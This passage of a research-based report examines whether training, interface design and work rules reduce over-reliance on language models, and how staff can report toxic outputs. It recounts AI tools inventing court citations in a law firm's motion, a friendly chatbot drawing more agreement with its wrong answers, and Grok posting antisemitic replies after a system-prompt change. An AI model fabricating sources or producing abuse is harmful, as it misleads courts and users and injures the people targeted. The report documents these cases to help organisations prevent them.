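These averages understate the harm from the faulty advice, because they include the three cases in which both groups could read sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the drop on those was about twice as large, at 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in correct diagnoses. Physicians who read the faulty advice probably did even worse, since the figures also include those who never opened it and so could not have been misled.

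Physicians still had a serious weakness on the faulty cases after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced that weakness.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. Physicians who received such advice scored 73.3%, while unaided physicians in the earlier trial scored 42.6%. But the two trials tested different physicians, possibly on different cases, so the comparison proves little. The patients in the later trial were also fictitious. With a real patient, a physician may discover a wrong diagnosis when a test comes back or the treatment fails, though sometimes too late.

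The team has since run a third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians. It tests a reminder to be careful, given at the moment of decision. As before, all the participants had completed AI training. To measure the training's effect, the researchers could put half of the next group on a waiting list and test everyone before that half starts the training.

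### The Sullivan & Cromwell case

Sullivan & Cromwell, the elite New York law firm, had done much of what regulators recommend before it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. It was acting for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, the holding company of what Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) calls a Cambodian forced-labour scam conglomerate. The liquidators needed the court's recognition to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for the victims.

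Nine days later the partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that AI tools had made up citations and misquoted real decisions in the motion, and that nobody at the firm had noticed.

Lawyers could use the firm's generative AI tools only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracked and verified completion. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes Dietderich's description of the modules, which warned repeatedly about invented cases, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations. They told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and made clear that failing to do so broke the firm's rules. The office manual also required an independent check of all AI output before it went to a court or client. The firm also had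 a procedure for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI was involved.

The people preparing the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review then missed the errors. The firm's list of corrections had about three dozen items over three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Above the Law counts roughly 40 errors across the motion and several related documents. The errors included wrong volume numbers, wrong page references and quotations that do not appear in the cases cited, and some were ordinary clerical mistakes.

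Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the problems. Earlier in the year, the firm's lawyers had themselves apologised to a judge in Washington state after failing to catch hallucinated material from a lawyer at another firm they were working with.

Training was not enough to prevent the errors in this case, even with a written policy and a separate review. Anyone who drafted the motion with the firm's own tools must have completed both modules, though someone using a private chatbot account could have avoided them. The course had covered the kinds of mistake that ended up in the motion, so the lawyers probably knew such mistakes could happen. An emergency motion leaves little time for checking, which may have contributed to the errors.

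The failure of the citation review matters at least as much as the failure of the training. The review missed human mistakes as well as the model's, so better knowledge of AI would not necessarily have fixed it.

But one case can't show that training has no effect. Suppose untrained lawyers would send out one AI-assisted filing in 200 with an invented citation, and training and review together reduce this to one in 2,000. A firm that makes 5,000 such filings a year would then send out two or three faulty ones instead of 25. It would still end up in the news, even though its safeguards had prevented about 90% of the errors.

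Dietderich told the judge that the firm was considering whether to strengthen its training and its review. Strengthening the review seems more likely to help, since the training already contained the right instruction. Judges also sometimes order training after an error. Wilbur reports that in 2024 a Texas lawyer who had submitted fabricated cases had to pay $2,000 and take a course on AI.

The harm the errors did outside the firm is hard to measure. Above the Law estimates that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks. The delay may also have left the victims with less money, depending on what happened to the cryptocurrency in the meantime.

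### What large trials of phishing training found

Employers have much more experience with training against phishing, in which attackers use emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Because this training is so common, researchers have tested it on thousands of people during their normal work.

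*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed eight months of these exercises in 2023 among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

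On average, the click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups with training. It depended far more on the email. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference for that message. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because few people paid attention to the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. People who never clicked saw no training. The 1.7 points therefore measure the benefit of running the programme rather than of studying its content. This is the more useful figure for employers, because they will be paying for training that many of their staff ignore.

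People who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who opened one without finishing it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, which could explain the difference without any learning. Ho and colleagues consider this less likely, because people who finished a page of plain advice did not do better. Their argument is reasonable, but people who finish a quiz may differ from people who finish a page of text.

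The hospital system also required an annual online course on computer security. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. Ho and colleagues conclude that it offers no meaningful protection. Their evidence here is weaker, because they had no group that had never taken the course and so could not detect a benefit that lasted all year. However, such a benefit is unlikely, because in earlier studies they cite, people's gains on security tests disappeared within one to five months.

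Other large trials have also been disappointing. Ho and colleagues report that in a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. A later, smaller study by Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but emails that merely warned of consequences worked just as well. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference in an earlier randomised trial.

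Studies without a control group had looked more promising because click rates fell over time, but Ho and colleagues point out that the later emails may just have been easier to recognise. An employer using language models could likewise credit training for an improvement that had another cause. If it trains its staff in March and its supplier releases a better model in April, errors will probably fall by the summer whether or not the training helped.

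There are several reasons not to assume that training about language models would have an equally small effect:

- A phishing email arrives unannounced among hundreds of others, so staff have to be suspicious all day. People know when they are using a language model, and a course can teach them a fixed routine for those occasions.
- Much of the phishing training lasted only seconds. It was closer to a disclaimer on a screen than to a workshop with planted errors.
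- Ignoring a suspicious email takes no effort, whereas rejecting a model's answer may mean doing an hour's work by hand. This would make training about language models less effective.
- Phishing emails often contain clues, such as an odd sender's address. An invented court case may look perfect, so practice in spotting fakes would help less than a habit of looking things up.

The phishing trials are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. They are better evidence that results from attentive volunteers may not apply to ordinary employees. They also did not measure harm, since clicking on an imitation email does the hospital no damage, and Ho and colleagues did not count real break-ins.

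### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would need a large employer, or several working together. It should randomise whole teams, because colleagues copy one another's habits and review one another's drafts. All teams would use the same model and follow the same review rules, and differ only in their training:

| Group | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | The tool and its instructions, with training later |
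| Online course | Modules with warnings and a rule to verify, like Sullivan & Cromwell's |
| Practice | Exercises with planted errors and immediate feedback |
| Time instead of training | No course at first, but the same number of hours set aside for checking |

The last group spends the training hours on its usual work, because staff could use that time for checking. If this group avoids as many errors as the trained staff, the course isn't worth its cost.

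Employers in the EU must take measures to support AI literacy, so they can't leave people untrained indefinitely. They could still train teams in a random order and compare the trained teams with those still waiting. But the comparison ends when the last team takes the course, so employers would have to make some teams wait a year to learn whether the benefit lasts that long.

The main outcome should be serious errors in work that has left the office. Specialists would check a random sample of documents against the original sources without knowing which training each team had received. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as serious. They should also record how long the work took and how often staff rejected a correct answer from the model.

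The sample should include all of a team's documents, even those written without a language model. A course may teach staff to stop using the model for their hardest tasks. The remaining AI-assisted documents would then contain fewer errors, even if staff made just as many mistakes doing the hard tasks without the model. Counting every document avoids this problem, although it makes the course's measured effect smaller if staff seldom use the model.

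The checkers should then follow up each serious error to see whether it caused anybody to lose money, a court case or their health. This would measure harm itself, but harm is so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. The table compares the approximate sample size needed to detect a fall in losses with the earlier ones for planted errors and serious errors. All three use the same statistical assumptions, and the rates are invented for illustration.

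| Outcome | Without training | With training | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee misses a planted error | 60% | 40% | 100 planted errors |
| Serious error leaves the office | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 documents |
| Somebody suffers a loss | 0.05% | 0.025% | 94,000 documents |

Even these numbers are too low for a trial that randomises teams, because documents from the same team tend to resemble one another. Suppose each team supplies 50 documents and the correlation between them is only 0.02. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02, which is almost two. To detect a halving of serious errors, the trial would need about 9,300 documents from 186 teams in each group. Checking all 18,600 documents would take about 9,300 hours at half an hour each.

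Halving the errors is also an optimistic assumption. In the hospital trial, training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%. If training on language models reduced serious errors by the same proportion, from 1% to about 0.9%, a trial would need about 164,000 documents in each group, before allowing for teams. No single employer is likely to pay specialists to check that many. A trial of realistic size could therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one. A small benefit might still be worthwhile if the course is cheap and the errors are very expensive.

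Law firms could run such a trial most cheaply, because software can check whether a cited case exists. If one filing in 1,000 from untrained teams contains an invented case, the trial would need about 47,000 filings in each group to detect a halving of that rate, or roughly twice as many if it randomises teams. A group of large firms could collect that many over time. The software would miss real cases that don't support the argument, so lawyers would still have to read a sample of the filings.

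## Do changes to the tool or to work rules do more than training?

An employer could change the tool its staff use, or the rules they work under, instead of training them. Such a change reaches everybody, including people who click through a course. In the hospital phishing trial, staff completed only 24% of the training sessions. Suppose 24% of staff finish a course on language models, and it cuts the share of wrong answers they accept by 20 percentage points but has no effect on anyone else. The average fall across all staff would be about five points. A change to the screen that cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten points for everybody would have about twice the effect.

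In experiments, several changes to the tool's interface have had effects of about that size. Some also made people reject more correct answers, as the lesson for Estonian students did.

### Explanations and sources

Language models usually give reasons for their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations help people spot errors. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, half of whose answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

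| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. (Wrong answers did well in general because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

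Commercial chatbots explain their answers by default, so the relevant comparison for an employer is between the second and fourth rows. Adding sources to an explained answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points and hardly affected agreement with right ones. This modest gain came from links that were real and relevant. Participants also wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, so invented references could do harm even if nobody opens them. In the study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

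Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the gap.

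Explanations may work better for people who can judge them. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues gave physicians a model's suggestions on radiology cases in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses increased the risk of following a wrong suggestion. Physicians can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check Theta's output.

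### Flagging doubtful answers

A tool can also mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 120 people to choose delivery vehicles by comparing cargo space with length. Participants used a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which was likely to give a wrong figure on the last of three tasks. One group saw plain text. A second saw a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other figures in green.

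On the last task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to ask again.

These conditions were unusually favourable for highlighting. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so red highlighting tended to mark a real error, and asking again tended to fix it. At work, a model may give a false figure a high probability and repeat it when asked again.

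Highlighting did less well in a broader comparison, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Its 400 participants solved logic problems from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed, leaving only the reasoning. The table covers the logic problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

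| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, although the second drop was not statistically significant. If following wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting right advice, then on these figures highlighting does more good than harm only when the model is wrong in more than about 44% of its disagreements with the user, and a good model will be wrong far less often than that.

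The reminder did best and costs nothing, but its advantage could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues compared the balance between good and bad reliance twelve times, across two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and this was the only significant improvement (p = 0.04). None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing a warning that appears every time.

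All three versions made people rate the advice as less helpful. On the bean task, people whose advice left out the final answer also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw the advice unchanged.

### A search button and a friendly tone

Many chatbots now come with a search engine alongside, so users can check an answer with one click. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, examined whether that is enough. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and a button that opened a web search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

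People still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to whether people checked.

The number of ordinary websites people visited was not related to their accuracy either. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which the web is misleading, so this doesn't mean that checking is useless. The chatbot's wrong answer was always a common wrong answer from the search results. For example, it named French Guiana, a French territory, as the country with the most forest per person. Someone who skimmed a few pages could easily find the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

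Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a way of checking, though their own analysis gives little support for this advice. People who used other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual. They may simply have been more capable or careful.

Half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep chatting, but otherwise gave the same answers as a neutral chatbot. When the warm chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as for the neutral one (p = 0.030). The estimate for right answers was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly affect how many questions participants got right. Employers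 that can set a chatbot's tone still have good reason to choose a neutral one, since it costs nothing.

The study probably understates over-reliance because Yazan and colleagues excluded people who had copied the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes. They had reason to doubt that these people were trying, but some office workers also copy answers this way.

### Making people think before they see the answer

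Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they can accept an answer. They may have to decide for themselves first, wait for the answer, or ask to see it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested different ways of presenting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to click a button, make an initial choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

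When the advice was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. Even with forcing, they identified the right ingredient for only 27% of these meals, compared with 49% among people who had no AI. Over all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), which implies people did roughly five points worse with forcing when the advice was right.

Participants rated the systems with forcing as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, while employers probably most want to reach those who don't.

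Newer tests with language models are less encouraging. Bo and colleagues had everyone in their experiment answer alone first, which is a form of forcing. On the logic problems, people still switched to unchanged advice 56% of the time when it was wrong and differed from their own answer.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested these functions on office-style writing tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed a model's plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Before deciding whether to accept them, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this was only in comparison with the what-if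 questions, and no version reduced over-reliance significantly compared with having no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although people who answered them accepted the most errors.

Forcing can also have side effects. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used a model to help write answers to personnel questions from a reference document. Forcing them to write first improved the answers overall but did not significantly offset the harm from hallucinations. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text, even where the two conflicted. Those who had been forced to write first used more of the model's text once that step was removed, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort. If that is typical, forcing doesn't build a lasting habit.

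Forcing may not work on professionals either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

### Rules for the work

Employers can change work rules even when they can't change the screen. The experiments provide mostly indirect evidence on these rules.

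An employer could require staff to open every source before sending out a document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people got 60.1% of questions right when they clicked on a source and 49.2% when they had one but didn't click. The 11-point gap probably overstates what a rule would achieve, because people who click by choice are likely to read more carefully than people who have to. Staff could also comply by opening each source and closing it unread. Asking them to copy out the passage that supports each claim would be harder to fake, but slower.

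Source checks also work poorly where the source is long or technical. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A mandatory check is therefore most likely to become a formality in these cases.

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relaxes because the other will also look. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Two who are equally careful and work independently will together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes and catches only half, they will together miss 25%, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

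Two reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and both reviewers always catch them, while each catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 80% of all errors, but together they miss 8%, twice the 4% they would miss if their mistakes were unrelated. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review missed the same errors as the drafters, which shows that adding a review does not guarantee that errors will be caught.

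Using senior reviewers won't prevent over-reliance if they see the model's answer first. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. In the consultation example, a colleague avoids this by reading original responses before seeing the summary. Each reviewer also has a different job, which makes it harder for them to rely on one another.

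Automated citation checkers can look up every cited case in a legal database and compare each quotation with the original text. They don't get tired, and they catch clerical mistakes as well as hallucinations. They are the best fit for rare, easily defined errors, which people are bad at watching for.

Citation-checking software can't easily tell whether a real case supports the argument. A lawyer who sees a green tick beside every citation may also stop reading the cases, and would then miss more of the subtle errors than before, which is an error of omission. If the checker is itself a language model, it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the draft, so a firm should test the checker on planted errors, as it would test its staff.

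**Limits on permitted tasks.** Where a model does badly, not using it can work better than any other remedy. The BCG consultants did best without GPT-4 and worst with it after training, so a rule against using it for that kind of problem would have done more good than the course did. Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment compared GPT-3.5 with an ordinary search engine among 90 people. On a task the model tended to get wrong, 93% of those with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the model.

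On the easy tasks, though, both groups did equally well, and people with the model averaged 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for those without it. Banning the model for all of these tasks would have doubled the time spent on them to prevent errors in a few. The employer has to know in advance which tasks those are, and they keep changing. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but found that current models could answer most of them. Employers have to retest the tasks on a forbidden list regularly, or the list will include things the model now does well and staff will learn to ignore it.

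Making one named person answer for each document gives that person more reason to check it, because they bear more of the loss from an error. Payment and feedback had a similar effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments, though people still followed most of the wrong advice. If the named person has no time to check or no power to delay the work, the rule only determines who gets blamed. It may also lead people to hide their use of a model, so the employer should make clear that using an approved tool is not a fault.

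### What training can do that design can't

Most organisations buy their AI tools from another company. They can choose between products and change some settings, but the provider decides how answers appear and can change the design at any time. Staff also use tools that their employer hasn't approved. Highlighting in the official chatbot doesn't help someone who pastes a contract into a private account at home, but a habit of checking might. The French pupils saw no on-screen prompt to question the chatbot's answers, yet those who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often as the others.

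Many design changes also depend on what the user knows. A link helps only people who open it and understand the page, and the contradiction about Brazil helps only people who do the sum. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. They were no more likely to check its answers, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This is only a correlation, and it relies on self-ratings, which have proved unreliable elsewhere. Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than knowledge of AI. To see that a model has misused a case, a lawyer needs to know what the case decided, which a two-hour course on hallucinations can't teach.

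Design changes and training were tested on such different tasks that the results can't settle which works better. When sources, reminders, highlighting and forcing worked, they mostly reduced acceptance of wrong answers by roughly 6 to 19 points, although highlighting cut wrong choices by about 30 points in Spatharioti and colleagues' favourable test. The Estonian lesson reduced acceptance by seven points, with a wide margin of error. On these figures, design changes did slightly better than a short text, but not better than practice. In the spacecraft simulator, experiencing failures in training reduced the share of people who overlooked the first missed alarm by far more than any of these amounts.

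Two studies combined training with changes to the tool or to work rules. In one of them, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy improved with the chatbot. All the students attended the lecture and ranked diagnoses before using the chatbot, so the pilot can't show whether either step helped.

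The randomised trial of nudges for physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, separates the effects of tool changes and training a little better. Half the physicians receive a nudge that tells them how accurate ChatGPT-5.1 usually is and adds a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. But all of them had completed at least ten hours of training on language models, according to the registry entry *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The trial can therefore measure what the nudge adds to training, but not the effect of the training itself.

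To measure the effects of training and a design change, separately and together, researchers would need four groups: one with training, one with the design change, one with both and one with neither. If training works mainly by teaching people to use links and warnings properly, the group with both should improve by more than the training-only and design-only groups' gains added together. If training and the design change mostly prevent the same errors, the group with both should improve by less than that total, and an employer could save money by choosing the cheaper option.

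## How can staff report toxic or offensive outputs, and do the reports help?

Toxic outputs are abusive, hateful, threatening, sexually offensive or otherwise harmful to the person who reads them. The checks described so far catch wrong answers, but they don't help an employee who finds an ethnic slur in a draft. Because toxic outputs do harm as soon as someone reads them, an organisation needs a way for staff to report them. A reporting system is fairly easy to set up, but it is much harder to find out whether the reports make a model less toxic.

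### Why models still produce toxic text

A language model learns from text that includes some abuse, so it can write abuse. Developers train it not to, which makes toxic outputs rare but doesn't rule them out. If only one output in 100,000 is toxic and 2,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, somebody in the organisation will still see one every two or three working days.

A change in a model's instructions can also suddenly make toxic outputs much more common. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI ran on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies. It praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to an AFP report in ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that it called itself "MechaHitler"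 at one point.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI later gave a different explanation, saying that an outdated line had accidentally been included in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, this line led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it, including extremist ones, and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming the prompt. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part too.

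The case is relevant to employers because they also write standing instructions for their tools and connect them to their own documents, in combinations that the provider may never have tested. This is one reason why an organisation that uses a model often sees a problem before the provider does. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems, that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers use a system in ways that nobody considered during development. Staff may also recognise a local term of abuse that a developer in another country would take for an ordinary word. Grok's posts were public, so anybody could complain about them, but a draft letter may have only one reader, who is then the only person able to report a problem with it.

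### Making a report

An employee who has just read something abusive shouldn't have to work out whom to tell. The example routine below combines providers' instructions with the details developers say they need.

1. Save the prompt, the output, the date and time, and the name and version of the tool.
2. Send them to one named contact inside the organisation.
3. Flag the output in the product, after dealing with any personal data.
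4. The contact rates the severity and finds out who else has seen the output.
5. Somebody speaks to the person affected and offers support.
6. The organisation restricts that use of the tool if the same thing could happen again.
7. The contact sends the provider a written description, and records the reply or the lack of one.

As an exception to the first step, nobody should save or forward an output that appears to show child sexual abuse, even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such material may be illegal, whether it is real or synthetic, and that few reporting systems give guidance on it. The employee should describe the output to the contact in words, and the contact should get legal advice on which authority to tell.

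Staff can easily forget to include the tool's version in a report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (for instance, through a website or another company's product) and where the user was. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Staff often can't see the version themselves, so the contact may have to get it from the IT department.

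How severe an output is depends on who read it as well as on the words. A simple scale could look like this:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A crude joke in a list of ideas, which nobody found upsetting | Record it and tell the provider |
| Medium | A slur or sexual remark in a draft that only staff have seen | Offer support the same day, and stop that use until somebody has tested it |
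| High | Abuse that reached a customer, a threat against a real person, or a fault that keeps recurring | Stop the tool for that task at once, apologise to those affected and search earlier outputs for the same fault |

Most outputs in the first two rows are near misses, because somebody deleted the text before it left the office. They are still worth recording, since the next one may get through. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers near misses in its comparison of nine safety-critical industries.

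Support for the person affected should come before any testing. The contact can offer to pass the task to a colleague, and shouldn't ask someone who has just read a slur to make the tool produce it again.

### What the feedback button sends

Most chatbots have a thumbs-down button under each answer. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users press it, then choose "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern". In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office programs, pressing a thumb button opens a pane where the user can describe what went wrong.

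A report can include more than an employee expects. According to Microsoft, every report that a Copilot user submits includes the prompt and the response. The user can also agree to send the chat history, the files that Copilot drew on, and log files that may contain names and email addresses. If the prompt contains a client's name, the user can't remove it from the report.

The provider has already processed the prompt behind a reported output, but submitting it as feedback can change how the provider uses it. Anthropic, for example, may use feedback to train its models. It first unlinks the feedback from the user's account, but that does not in itself remove a client's name from the text. A safer method is to recreate the fault in a new chat with invented names and report that chat instead.

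A report can also omit the cause of the problem. Anthropic's feedback data doesn't include raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the conversation. This protects confidential files, but if the model repeats a slur from one of them, the provider won't see the source, so the staff member has to identify it in the written description.

Employers should check that the feedback button is switched on before telling staff to use it. Microsoft lets administrators switch it off, and so does Anthropic on its business plans, according to its *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. A law firm might have good reason to switch it off, but its staff will then need another way to report. In Microsoft's services for US government customers, users can by default only give a thumbs up or down or pick an issue from a list. Administrators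 can allow written comments, but Microsoft never collects prompts, responses or screenshots from these customers. An official reporting a slur must therefore describe it in a comment, if the administrator allows comments.

Staff should also know who can see their reports. At Microsoft, two senior types of administrator can see who submitted feedback, while others can read it without the name. Some employees may not report an output because the prompt reveals what they were doing, or because they don't want a reputation for complaining. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists anonymity as one of seven features that distinguish reporting systems. Allowing anonymous reports may bring in more of them, but the contact can't ask the person for details or offer them support. Letting people give their name only to the contact is a reasonable compromise.

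### An example: a slur in a draft letter

Suppose a housing association gives its staff an assistant that can read case files and draft letters. A caseworker asks it to answer a tenant who has complained about noise. The draft uses an ethnic slur for the neighbours, and the caseworker belongs to the ethnic group it targets.

The caseworker saves the prompt and the draft, notes the time, and calls the contact. The prompt contains the tenant's name and address, so the caseworker doesn't press the feedback button. The contact rates the case as medium, because no tenant has seen the letter, and offers to give the case to somebody else. The IT department searches the letters sent in the past three months for the same word and finds none. If it had found one, the association would have had to raise the rating and apologise to whoever received the letter.

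A different colleague then recreates the case with invented names. The original case file included an earlier email in which the tenant had used the slur. Six of 20 drafts contain the slur when the invented file includes a similar email, and none of 20 do when it doesn't. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02), so the assistant is probably copying the tenant's word. It might still produce the slur without the email, since none in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

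For now, the association stops the assistant from reading tenants' emails when it drafts letters, but doesn't change its other uses. It decides against a filter that deletes the word everywhere, because housing staff also have to record harassment, and a record that omits what the harasser said is less useful as evidence.

The contact sends the provider this description: "When an incoming email contains an ethnic slur, the assistant uses the slur as its own description of people in about 30% of drafts. It should use neutral wording." The contact adds the version, the invented case file and the steps to reproduce the fault. This follows Microsoft's advice to report one issue at a time, with a specific title and the steps that lead to it.

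Nine days later, the provider replies that it has changed the assistant's instructions. The colleague runs the test again, and all 20 drafts are clean. If the fault still occurred in 30% of drafts, a test would produce 20 clean drafts less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the assistant's behaviour has changed.

The same test would be almost worthless for a rare fault. If the slur had appeared in one draft in 200, all 20 drafts would be clean about 90% of the time even if nobody had fixed anything. The association would need about 600 clean drafts to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 200. For the same reason, a provider that tries a prompt a few times and sees nothing wrong has not shown that the employee was mistaken.

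The caseworker caught the slur by reading the draft. A colleague who relied on the assistant and sent the letter unread would have passed the slur on to a tenant, so the habit of checking drafts protects people from toxic outputs as well as false ones.

### Which reports EU law requires

The EU's AI Act would probably not require the housing association to report the slur to an authority. The Act's reporting rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or law enforcement, and an assistant that drafts routine letters would not normally count as one.

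The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use AI systems (deployers). If deployers have reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

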